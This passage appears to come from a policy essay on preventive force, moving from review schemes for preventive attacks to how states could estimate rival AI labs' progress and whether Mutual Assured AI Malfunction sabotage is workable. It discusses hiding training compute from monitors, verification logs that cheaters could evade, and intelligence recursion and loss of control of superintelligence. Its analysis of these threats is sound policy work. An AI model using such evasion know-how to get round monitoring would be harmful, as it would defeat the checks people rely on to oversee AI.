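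On this view, the requirement that a threat be imminent is a rule of thumb for avoiding mistakes. A state that waits usually learns more and has time to find errors in its reasoning. The earlier it wants to attack, the stronger its evidence should be, unless delay would do great harm. A government facing a danger two years away has a strong reason to wait, which it would not have if it were all-knowing.

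Dipert used computer simulations to try to put a number on the threshold. In the simulated game, two players repeatedly chose whether to attack. Some attacked when they expected their opponent to attack, and they were sometimes wrong. With certain settings, these preventive strategies caused less total destruction than simple retaliation, but total destruction increased once mistaken attacks rose much above 10 percent of cases. He therefore suggests that a state should be about 90 percent accurate in predicting attacks.

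The simulations cast doubt on Luban's claim that a policy of prevention must lead to more war, but the 10 percent figure is a weak guide for real governments. Dipert says it was highly sensitive to the payoffs and other settings. He also does not make clear whether the figure is the chance of attacking an innocent opponent or the share of attacks that are mistaken, which can differ greatly. In the earlier example of suspected states, analysts raised a false alarm over only 10 percent of the innocent ones, yet about 70 percent of their alarms were false because so few states were guilty.

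Dipert's threshold clearly forbids the hypothetical attack. It would probably do so even if the agencies were 95 percent sure of the programme, because the state would still have to show that the rival would eventually use the weapon, and agencies can seldom be nearly certain about intent. Dipert applied the same test to the Iraq war. He thought it had been rational to believe that Iraq had chemical weapons, although it had none, but he doubted that those weapons alone were a sufficient threat. The test also required strong evidence of nuclear and biological weapons, and he thought the evidence had almost certainly failed to meet it.

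He also argues against promising never to use preventive force, since a hostile state could then arm without fear of attack. That is a good reason to avoid the promise but a weaker reason to attack on doubtful evidence, because a rival that expects an attack whether or not it arms has little reason to refrain from arming.

### Review before and after an attack

Any of these standards can fail if the state that wants to attack is the only judge of whether it has met them. Dipert suggests consulting allies, since a failure to persuade friendly countries that have their own intelligence services is strong evidence that the case is inadequate. In 2003, France and Germany were unconvinced, while Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland supported the United States. Dipert thought this support was probably enough, but it was weaker evidence than it seemed because intelligence services had been sharing reports.

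Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, proposed a more formal check in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). Before attacking, a state would sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would then present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body review the attack afterwards. The reviewers would assess whether the state's claims had been accurate and its use of force proportionate.

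A state that had attacked without good grounds would face penalties. It might have to pay compensation, and if it was occupying the other country, it would lose much of its power to make decisions there. States that had opposed an attack would also face penalties if the review went against them. Buchanan and Keohane wanted both sides to take responsibility for their claims, since a government can do harm by blocking a necessary attack as well as by launching a needless one.

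A penalty for attacking when there is no programme would raise the action threshold. If the penalty equalled the cost of the attack in the earlier example, the threshold would rise from 20 percent to about 33 percent. A penalty four times as large would raise it to about 56 percent. Even the smaller penalty would make the hypothetical attack a bad choice for a government that cared only about its own losses.

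Before imposing a penalty, the reviewers would need to ask whether the evidence supported the government's estimate and whether officials had reported it accurately. A government that honestly reported a 30 percent chance of finding weapons and found none would not have made a false statement, since it had said that finding none was the most likely result. Punishing every attack that found no weapons would deter some that were worth the risk, but governments would have less reason to check their intelligence before attacking if reviewers excused every honest mistake.

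Opponents of an attack would be harder to judge. If the Council blocked an attack and the rival never tested a bomb, outsiders might never learn whether it had once had a programme. The review would also work less well after the kind of raid Gray recommends than after an invasion, because a raid leaves less evidence to examine.

### Secrecy, speed and vetoes

A government may be unable to publish its best evidence without exposing a spy or warning the target. This is a serious objection to making it present its case to the Council, where some members might be friendly to the target. A state could instead lodge the evidence under seal with a few trusted outsiders and let the reviewers open it later. That would protect the source for a time and stop officials from changing their story, though it would not help other governments decide how to vote.

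Surprise is harder to preserve, because a rival that knew the Council was debating an attack could move its equipment or hide its scientists. *The Preventive Use of Force* acknowledges that a state learns more by waiting but may find it harder to act. Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but stopping it had become much harder. Still, a state that says it cannot wait a few months for review is describing a threat closer to imminent. If the rival is two years from a weapon, the state has time for a hearing, unless the rival can put the programme beyond the reach of an attack much sooner.

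In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general also relied on this difference. According to Steinberg, it argued that when the Council refuses to authorise force against a threat that is not imminent, the worried state has time to try other means and, if those fail, to return to the Council. The panel proposed that Council members consider how serious the threat is and whether force has a proper purpose, is the last resort, is proportionate and would do more good than harm. These questions are useful, but countries that disagreed about Iraq could easily have answered them differently.

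The largest obstacle is the veto held by each of the Council's five permanent members, any of which could use it to protect itself or an ally. Some people consider the veto a useful safeguard. Inis Claude, a scholar of international organisation, compared it to a fuse that shuts off the Council when the great powers are in sharp conflict. Buchanan and Keohane proposed letting a state blocked in the Council take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would conduct its own reviews before and after an attack.

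A coalition of democracies would avoid Russian and Chinese vetoes, but its members would have to decide which countries were democratic enough to join, and they might share the attacker's fears and intelligence. Buchanan and Keohane became sceptical of the idea in a later article, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, and preferred an arrangement under which a state agrees in advance that others may intervene under specified conditions. This answers the objection about sovereignty, but a state secretly building a bomb is unlikely to agree to it.

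A veto could also stop the penalties. To prevent this, they suggested that the Council agree beforehand to treat votes on the review as procedural, since a procedural vote needs nine members and no permanent member can veto it. The attacking state could put money for compensation into an account it did not control. The United States and Iran used such an arrangement in 1981 when they settled the hostage crisis.

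A powerful state would still have to agree to all this, and it might because a credible review would make other countries more willing to help. The Security Council approved the 1991 Gulf War, and other countries paid about 80 percent of the cost. It did not approve the 2003 invasion, and in the early stages the United States paid more than 80 percent itself. The difference had other causes too, since Iraq had already invaded Kuwait in 1990, so the threat did not depend on a forecast. But a government that wants others to share the cost of preventive force has some reason to let them examine its evidence.

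### When one leader decides

No such system exists, so the decision usually rests with a national leader and a few advisers. A leader can act quickly and read secret reports without showing them to rivals. He can also be cautious, as Bush was when he declined to bomb Syria because the intelligence judgment was low-confidence. But that caution depends on his character and on what his advisers tell him. Steinberg warns that the small circle involved in covert operations may leave out people with important information and may be too optimistic about avoiding the consequences.

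Leaders face some checks at home. A legislature may have to vote on a war, journalists may obtain dissenting assessments, and voters can remove a government that misled them. But Tulsi Gabbard told US senators in 2026 that only the president could determine whether a threat was imminent, which would weaken the check that intelligence agencies provide. Elections also do not reliably punish leaders for acting on faulty intelligence. American voters re-elected Bush in November 2004, shortly after the Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons, and British voters re-elected Tony Blair's government six months later. Voters in both countries were judging much more than the intelligence on Iraq, and Iraqis, who had suffered most from the mistake, could not vote in either election.

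In the hypothetical case, a leader who accepts a 20 percent threshold could order a raid without telling anyone outside his government that there was probably no programme. He could announce afterwards that he had destroyed one, and few people who already distrusted the target would believe its denial. Under Buchanan and Keohane's proposal, he would have to present his evidence before the raid. He might still exaggerate, but the reviewers could later compare what he had said with what his agencies had told him.

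## Judging how close a rival AI lab is to dangerous capability

Experts reviewing an attack would find it harder to say what should count as evidence against an AI lab than against a suspected nuclear site, because they know what a nuclear weapons programme consists of. The AI capabilities that worry governments most include breaking into well-defended computer networks, helping people make biological weapons, and doing AI research well enough to build stronger systems with little human help. A company can develop any of these while training a system to write software for paying customers.

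States may want to estimate how close a rival's AI lab is to dangerous capability. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the 2025 proposal that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, assumes that they can. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways these estimates could be wrong. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and fear a breakthrough when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service (a false positive), or they might miss a Chinese laboratory's adoption of a powerful new model design (a false negative).

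### Why AI has no equivalent of fissile material

A nuclear bomb needs a roughly known amount of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors who can weigh a stockpile can estimate how many bombs it would make. A stockpile of a given size would make about the same number in any country.

The closest candidate in AI has been training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, developers set it problems and reward good answers. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, when the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a stronger model. That link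 has since weakened because developers now get much of their improvement from later stages of training and from data that other models generate.

California's AI safety law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less, including some that advanced the state of the art. Public estimates of training compute had typically been too high, and most of the recent gains in capability had come from algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ can miss powerful models, and Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵.

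Any fixed threshold for training compute would soon be out of date. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. Nuclear inspectors would have the same problem if the uranium needed for a bomb shrank by five-sixths every year. Compute still limits what a laboratory can do, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using it as a first filter to pick out models for closer testing. A foreign government could use the same filter, but it could test a rival's models only with the rival's permission.

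OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has proposed another measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Kaplan replied with figures for OpenAI's own models, which Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many tests.

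| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predicted text about equally well, but reinforcement learning made o3 much more capable than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicted text best but still scored below o3. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. A state that wants reassurance about a rival needs the upper bound. It also cannot use loss to rank laboratories, because each one calculates it on its own data.

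An index of test scores comes closer to measuring ability itself, but it has no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, compares such indexes to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same gain as one from 85 to 100. Nobody knows which score marks the start of danger. When OpenAI published its loss figures, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which level, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. AI developers may have to test a finished model to find out what it can do, whereas physicists can calculate how much uranium a bomb needs before anyone builds one.

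### Chips and electric power

A laboratory has to obtain chips and electricity before it can train a large model. Analysts who follow chip sales, export licences and power contracts may therefore get many months' warning, more than almost any other evidence would give. But these records indicate the largest effort the laboratory could make, which may be far larger than its actual effort.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing in 2025. A leading company uses many of its chips to serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives two hypothetical examples of how a company might divide its computing, with research on stronger capabilities taking 66 percent in one and 20 percent in the other. An analyst who knew only how many chips the company owned could not tell which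 division it used.

Outsiders overestimated Anthropic's compute because they assumed that models as capable as its own must have taken an enormous amount to train. Analysts who apply the same assumption to a rival with a moderate number of chips will underestimate how capable a model it can build.

### The DeepSeek surprise

The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025, when it released a model called R1. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek had spent considerably less than American companies spent on their leading models and needed much less infrastructure. Its developers partly credited better algorithms. The release shocked financial markets and much of the AI industry.

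It may also have surprised American intelligence. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication quoted by AI Frontiers, reported that senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The publication inferred that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research to give a warning. This is indirect evidence, since officials can be surprised by something their agencies told them about.

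Secrecy explains little of the surprise. DeepSeek published a technical report on the model underlying R1 in December 2024, so analysts could have read about its methods a month before R1's release, though they would also have had to recognise that unusually efficient training mattered more than a modest supply of chips. DeepSeek then let anyone download R1, which immediately ended the uncertainty. If a laboratory made a similar advance but kept the model to itself, other governments could be left relying on their count of its chips.

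### Data centres from above

Satellites can photograph the buildings that house the chips. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), examines how much these images reveal. In a 50-centimetre-resolution image, an analyst can pick out large flat-roofed halls, electrical substations, gas turbines, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment.

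These images are most useful during construction. In April 2025 Khazna, a company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its new data centre at Ajman were complete. An image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. A government that trusted the announcements could have credited the Emirates with 100 megawatts of AI computing more than a year too early.

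Overhead pictures can also reveal what a company has not declared. Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, showed 35 gas turbines in the spring of 2025, although the company had permits for only 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained. Epoch AI estimated from the site's cooling equipment that Colossus used between 200 and 500 megawatts, a range that included the published figure of 300.

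The upper end of that range is two and a half times the lower end, and the analyst still does not know which chips are inside or what they are being used for. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number or type of chips. FAS accepts that satellites cannot see the chips but thinks broad estimates of capacity are still useful. Once a site is running, its exterior changes little. An analyst can tell from cars in the car park that people are at work, but not whether they are training a new model or running an old one for customers.

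A data centre typically takes 18 to 30 months to plan and build, so a government can get early warning of a large new site. But Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about a sixfold increase every 18 months. If analysts count only a rival's finished sites, their estimates will soon be far out of date. If they include unfinished sites, they have to guess when those will open.

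### Test scores and the gap between China and the United States

A government can learn much more by testing a rival's models than by photographing its data centres. Leading Chinese companies increasingly let anyone download their models, so American officials can run them on their own computers and test them on tasks that matter for security.

Good tests do not stay useful for long, however. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, stop separating the best models within years or even months, because those models all score near the top. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

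The choice of test can also change the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on several measures but not on WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. The reason may be that developers had not trained their models for those conditions.

Estimates of how far China trails the United States have the same weakness. Bloomberg Intelligence put the average performance gap at 10 to 15 percent over the year before June 2026, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap had shrunk to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent, but it appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper with an interest in reporting good news. In late November, however, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat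 as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

These figures can all be right. A gap of 3 percent amounts to about three months if the best American score rises by 12 percent a year, but nine months if it rises by 4 percent a year because the test is nearly saturated. Comparisons of released models also leave out whatever each country's labs have not released.

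### Distillation

A laboratory can also raise its scores by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It might ask a leading American model a million questions and train its own model on the answers. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts told Fortune that Chinese laboratories had also progressed by becoming more efficient (Osmonbekov 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*).

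Both explanations fit the same test score, but they lead to different forecasts. If Chinese models improved mainly by copying, they should fall behind when American companies cut off access, and they would have trouble taking the lead because they need a stronger model to copy. If they improved mainly through efficiency, they could keep gaining on American ones and perhaps overtake them.

Distillation can therefore lead analysts to overestimate how well a laboratory could do on its own and underestimate how soon it will have a dangerous model. A laboratory with few chips might develop a dangerous model by copying one that took far more compute to develop, and an analyst who counted its chips would not expect this.

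### Models that only their developers have seen

Test scores also arrive late. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 the best models inside American companies were about two months ahead of the public ones. The institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, does not explain how it reached this figure. The delay can be longer, as when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later.

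The difference was probably larger by the end of 2026. In November, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their strongest models could ever be safe to release (Mills, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Its sources described systems far more capable than anything on the market (Faisal, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*, 2026). Anthropic's own charts support part of this account. They include three internal models from August, September and November, and the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

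The US government may not know about such models either. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of powerful models that companies plan to release. Officials can test a model for up to 30 days before its developer shares it with trusted partners. The America First Policy Institute says it is unclear whether they can also test a model that is still in development. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department's order named those two models and did not cover a successor to Mythos that some reports suggest Anthropic finished training later that month.

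The US government knows even less about Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model. The institute wants companies to disclose any model that matches or beats their best, whatever its stage of development. Foreign governments cannot demand this disclosure, but one with a spy inside a lab may know more about the lab's models than the lab's own government does.

### A change of pace that outsiders saw late

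OpenAI's loss figures show that an important change can stay hidden for months. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots the results for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The public learned of the change nine months after it began, and only because OpenAI chose to reveal it. Pachocki published the figures on 22 November 2026, although he knew they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

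gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that public information largely explains the jump. It was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Careful observers might therefore have anticipated the jump. If gw is right, OpenAI was partly catching up, and the rapid fall may not continue.

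Specialists disagree about what happened even when they have the data. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text. Two broader indexes of capability show no such break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

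More access to a lab does not necessarily settle how close it is to dangerous capability. In October 2026, METR's staff went inside Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain. Even if a spy copied every relevant file from a rival lab, analysts might still be able to make only a low-confidence estimate.

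### Publications and staff

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. An analyst can infer less when an AI company stops publishing, because a company with a dangerous model and one protecting its profits would both stay quiet. Companies keep their training compute secret mainly for competitive reasons, and Kaplan says they rarely share loss data.

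Published papers can show which methods a lab understands, but they usually appear after the work is done, and the lab decides what to leave out. Staff movements may give earlier clues. If a lab hires many specialists in computer intrusion, or if its well-known researchers stop attending conferences, its priorities may have changed. But it may want the specialists to protect its own systems, and researchers miss conferences for many reasons.

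Employees who talk to journalists can reveal things that no paper would. Axios had more than two dozen sources, which is far better than relying on a single source like Curveball. But those sources were not fully independent, since people at the same company read the same internal reports and hear the same arguments. Employees who speak to journalists may also be more worried than their colleagues. Their phrase "far more capable" is a useful warning, but an analyst cannot convert it into a date or a test score.

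### Secret sources

Spies or hackers could in principle obtain the evidence that outsiders lack, such as loss curves, internal test results and records of what each group of chips is doing. A well-placed source might report within days. According to AI Frontiers, China has the easier task, because security at American laboratories is lax and China's government has much more freedom to watch people at home. The United States would struggle to infiltrate Chinese laboratories, which have close ties to the state.

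Spying on several laboratories at once also takes many people. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models, some at several sites. An agency that watches the three most famous could miss a fourth, much as the world overlooked DeepSeek.

A rival that knows it is being watched may plant false information. AI Frontiers suggests that a state such as China might spread disinformation that understates its progress, to avoid sabotage. Laboratories also have an incentive to exaggerate their progress to attract investors, customers and talented staff. An analyst who receives a disappointing internal test result therefore has to consider whether the rival wanted it found. Because rivals have reasons both to understate and to exaggerate their progress, the analyst cannot correct for deception by always adjusting estimates in the same direction.

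Information that reveals how advanced an AI laboratory is may also help another laboratory catch up, much as nuclear inspectors who check a military base also learn how to attack it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could "accelerate other AI developers". A company that discovers a foreign spy cannot tell whether the spy came to measure its progress or steal its technology, and may tighten security in ways that make its progress harder to estimate later.

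### Hidden and distributed computing

Everything so far assumes that analysts know where to look. To estimate how much computing a state would have to hide, suppose that one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. These figures roughly match Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022.

| Operations in the training run | Duration | Chips needed | Power |
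|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 100 days | About 29,000 | About 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 300 days | About 9,600 | About 14 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 100 days | About 2,900 | About 4 megawatts |

The FAS study focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities and lack clear features. All three of these training runs would fit in a smaller site. Newer chips would need even less space and power.

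A state could also divide the work among sites too small to stand out in overhead imagery. Five sites of 8 megawatts each could train one model if they regularly exchanged their results over a network. Communication between distant sites is slower than within one building, so engineers would have to make the sites exchange data less often and accept some loss of efficiency.

The easiest place to hide an AI project may be a data centre that everyone already knows about. A company with hundreds of thousands of chips could move a tenth of them from serving customers to a secret project without changing the building. If those chips were already busy, the building's electricity use would not change much either.

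Kaplan's disclosure made such projects look more feasible. In another LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that the disclosure is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because unmonitored clusters may already be big enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered only most of its models, so the largest may have taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

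The final training run is only part of the work. Researchers run many experiments to find methods that work, and a secret project would have to run its own or get the methods from someone else. It would also need skilled staff and chips, both of which leave traces. A state is therefore more likely to successfully hide a project that uses known methods than one that has to discover them.

### What verification could add

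A company that wanted to reassure others could let them check how it uses its chips. Dean and Larsen propose that each company log every computing job, recording the chip-hours used, the type of work and the model involved. The company would then publish the share of its computing that went to research on stronger capabilities, and auditors would check the logs.

Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be much better than guessing from satellite pictures, but it may not be enough for a very large company. If a company had a million chips like those in the table and could misreport 6 percent of them, it would have 60,000 chips for a secret project. Those chips could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 48 days.

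In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. These evaluators could catch a false report much sooner than a foreign intelligence agency.

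All of this depends on consent. Logs and resident auditors cover only the sites a company declares, so they cannot reveal a secret one. The inspectors who missed Iraq's nuclear programme before 1990 had the same limitation. Satellite images, power records and chip sales could help inspectors find undeclared sites. If a country had imported 500,000 advanced chips and its companies could account for only 420,000, inspectors would have 80,000 to ask about. But some of those might be broken, in storage or smuggled abroad, and even an honest government might be unable to trace them all.

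### What a training run reveals about intent

A state that knew exactly what its rival's best model could do would still have to judge how the rival intended to use it. An AI laboratory gives even fewer clues about intent than a nuclear plant does. Power reactors usually run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent, so a stockpile enriched to 60 percent suggests an interest in weapons. Training a model to write software involves no comparable step that only a military project would need.

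From outside, training a commercial product, a defensive tool or a weapon would look the same. Anthropic's two strongest models, Mythos and Fable, are an example. According to the America First Policy Institute, Fable is a version of Mythos with reduced abilities in areas such as computer intrusion and biology. Anthropic sells Fable to the public and gives Mythos to selected partners, some of whom use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. An attacker could use the same ability to find flaws and exploit them.

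A large training run is very weak evidence of hostile intent. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival laboratory works mainly for its country's armed forces. If military and commercial laboratories are equally likely to begin a large run, news of a run should leave the estimate at 20 percent.

A rival laboratory's actions are better evidence of its purpose when they would cost a commercial laboratory money. Suppose that 40 percent of military laboratories, but only 10 percent of commercial ones, would take most of their chips away from paying customers. If the rival did this, a government that had put the chance of a military purpose at 20 percent should raise it to 50 percent. The government would still have an even chance of being wrong if it treated the laboratory as military, since a company may give up sales for a few months to finish its next product.

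A laboratory's purpose may not settle the matter, because its government can change that purpose. AI Frontiers notes that the Chinese state can require leading companies to assist it at any time. In the United States, government restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable from every user, including Americans, in June 2026. A company might train a model entirely for business and discover only afterwards that it is unusually good at breaking into power grids. Its government would then decide whether to use that ability, so no spy could have reported the decision during training.

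## Whether such estimates could justify sabotaging an AI project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would have reason to stop a rival's most ambitious AI projects even without knowing how the rival meant to use them. Their concern is superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that built and kept control of such a system could dominate all the others. If it lost control, the system might endanger everyone, including its builders. They conclude that states would sabotage such a project before a rival could finish it, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on that threat to deter states from starting one.

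This argument reduces but does not remove the need to judge a rival's intent, because a country that kept control of its AI would still have to choose to dominate others. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Israel applied the same kind of worst-case analysis to Iran. However, a country could lose control of its AI without any hostile intent, so even an ally might want to prevent that.

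### The case for mutual sabotage

A country with the only superintelligence could speed up all its military research at once. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two kinds of advantage that might follow. With "subnuclear dominance", for example, the country could suddenly disable a rival's infrastructure, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", the country could also escape retaliation, perhaps by locating every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher.

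Fear of a rising rival has led people to consider preventive force before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. But the United States attacked neither country, and both developed nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take one year. A country that started six months before its rival would make five years of progress, at the old rate, before the rival began.

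Hendrycks and colleagues think other states could detect such a project, partly by spying on AI companies. States could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, rather than rely on spies alone. An AI inspector might one day examine a data centre's code on site and report only whether the centre was building a forbidden model. The researchers call this idea speculative but increasingly plausible.

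In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe an escalation ladder that starts with spying and rises through covert interference, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. They expect physical attacks to be unnecessary, but advise states to build large data centres far from cities in case such attacks happen. The standoff created by these threats is supposed to last only until states can verify an agreement on how to develop AI safely.

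Hendrycks and Khoja call such sabotage "preemption", although it is prevention, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that seeking total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. But training a model is even harder to describe as an armed attack than building a weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments come to understand the danger.

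### Poor proxies for progress

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that MAIM relies too heavily on computing power, chips and data centres, which outsiders can observe. DeepSeek's release showed that new algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much, and these are much harder to see.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could drive states to escalate too early or by mistake, but reply that this is a problem with any race to superintelligence, not MAIM in particular, and that their proposals for inspections and clearer communication would reduce it. They are right that MAIM did not create the uncertainty. But if states would otherwise respond to an alarming report by spending more on their own research, a policy of sabotage would make a false alarm much more dangerous. Their reply therefore depends on their belief that states would attack one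 another's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

A recursion is in one way easier to look for than dangerous capability in general, because it is a specific activity. But it would be hard to tell when AI research had become "fully autonomous", because AI already does part of it at leading laboratories and people may hand over the rest gradually. Even Anthropic's researchers were unsure how much AI was speeding up their work, and a foreign agency would have to judge from much less evidence whether people were still in charge.

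### A breakthrough faster than detection

Arnold also fears that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and deploy it before its rivals understood what had happened. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a "fast takeoff", in which AI becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, has suggested that a recursion might take days to weeks. On either timescale, a government would have little time to check a report and decide what to do about it.

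Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also thinks this pace would probably give China time to notice an American recursion. If progress were much slower, the United States might never get far enough ahead to threaten China.

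But months may not be enough, since the public took nine months to learn of OpenAI's faster progress. If an intelligence agency took as long to recognise a recursion that lasted a year, its government would have three months to confirm the finding and act. If the recursion lasted six months, the warning would come too late. Agencies might do better than the public, but nobody has tested how quickly they would recognise something that has never happened.

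Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could agree on earlier limits if a recursion proved too fast to stop. Companies would reach a limit on the size of a training run, for instance, well before AI systems took over research. This would give more warning but also more false alarms, because many companies that crossed an early limit would never attempt a recursion.

The shortage of time could also lead both sides to fear an attack. Arnold describes a spiral in which each government decides to strike first because it expects to be attacked if its rival believes it is close to superintelligence. This could happen even if neither government were close, as long as each thought that the other believed it was.

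### Scattered and fortified projects

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers might spread training across many sites or hide it underground. Developers could also rebuild damaged data centres or move their work elsewhere. A saboteur could therefore be wrong about both where a project was and how long an attack would delay it.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a data centre hidden underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals would have years to notice the construction. They concede that AI development may need less centralisation in the far future, and they hope AI inspectors could then monitor it. Arnold objects that such inspectors do not yet exist and may arrive too late. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article,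 a defender of MAIM suggested that states might agree to keep their computing centralised so that it stayed vulnerable.

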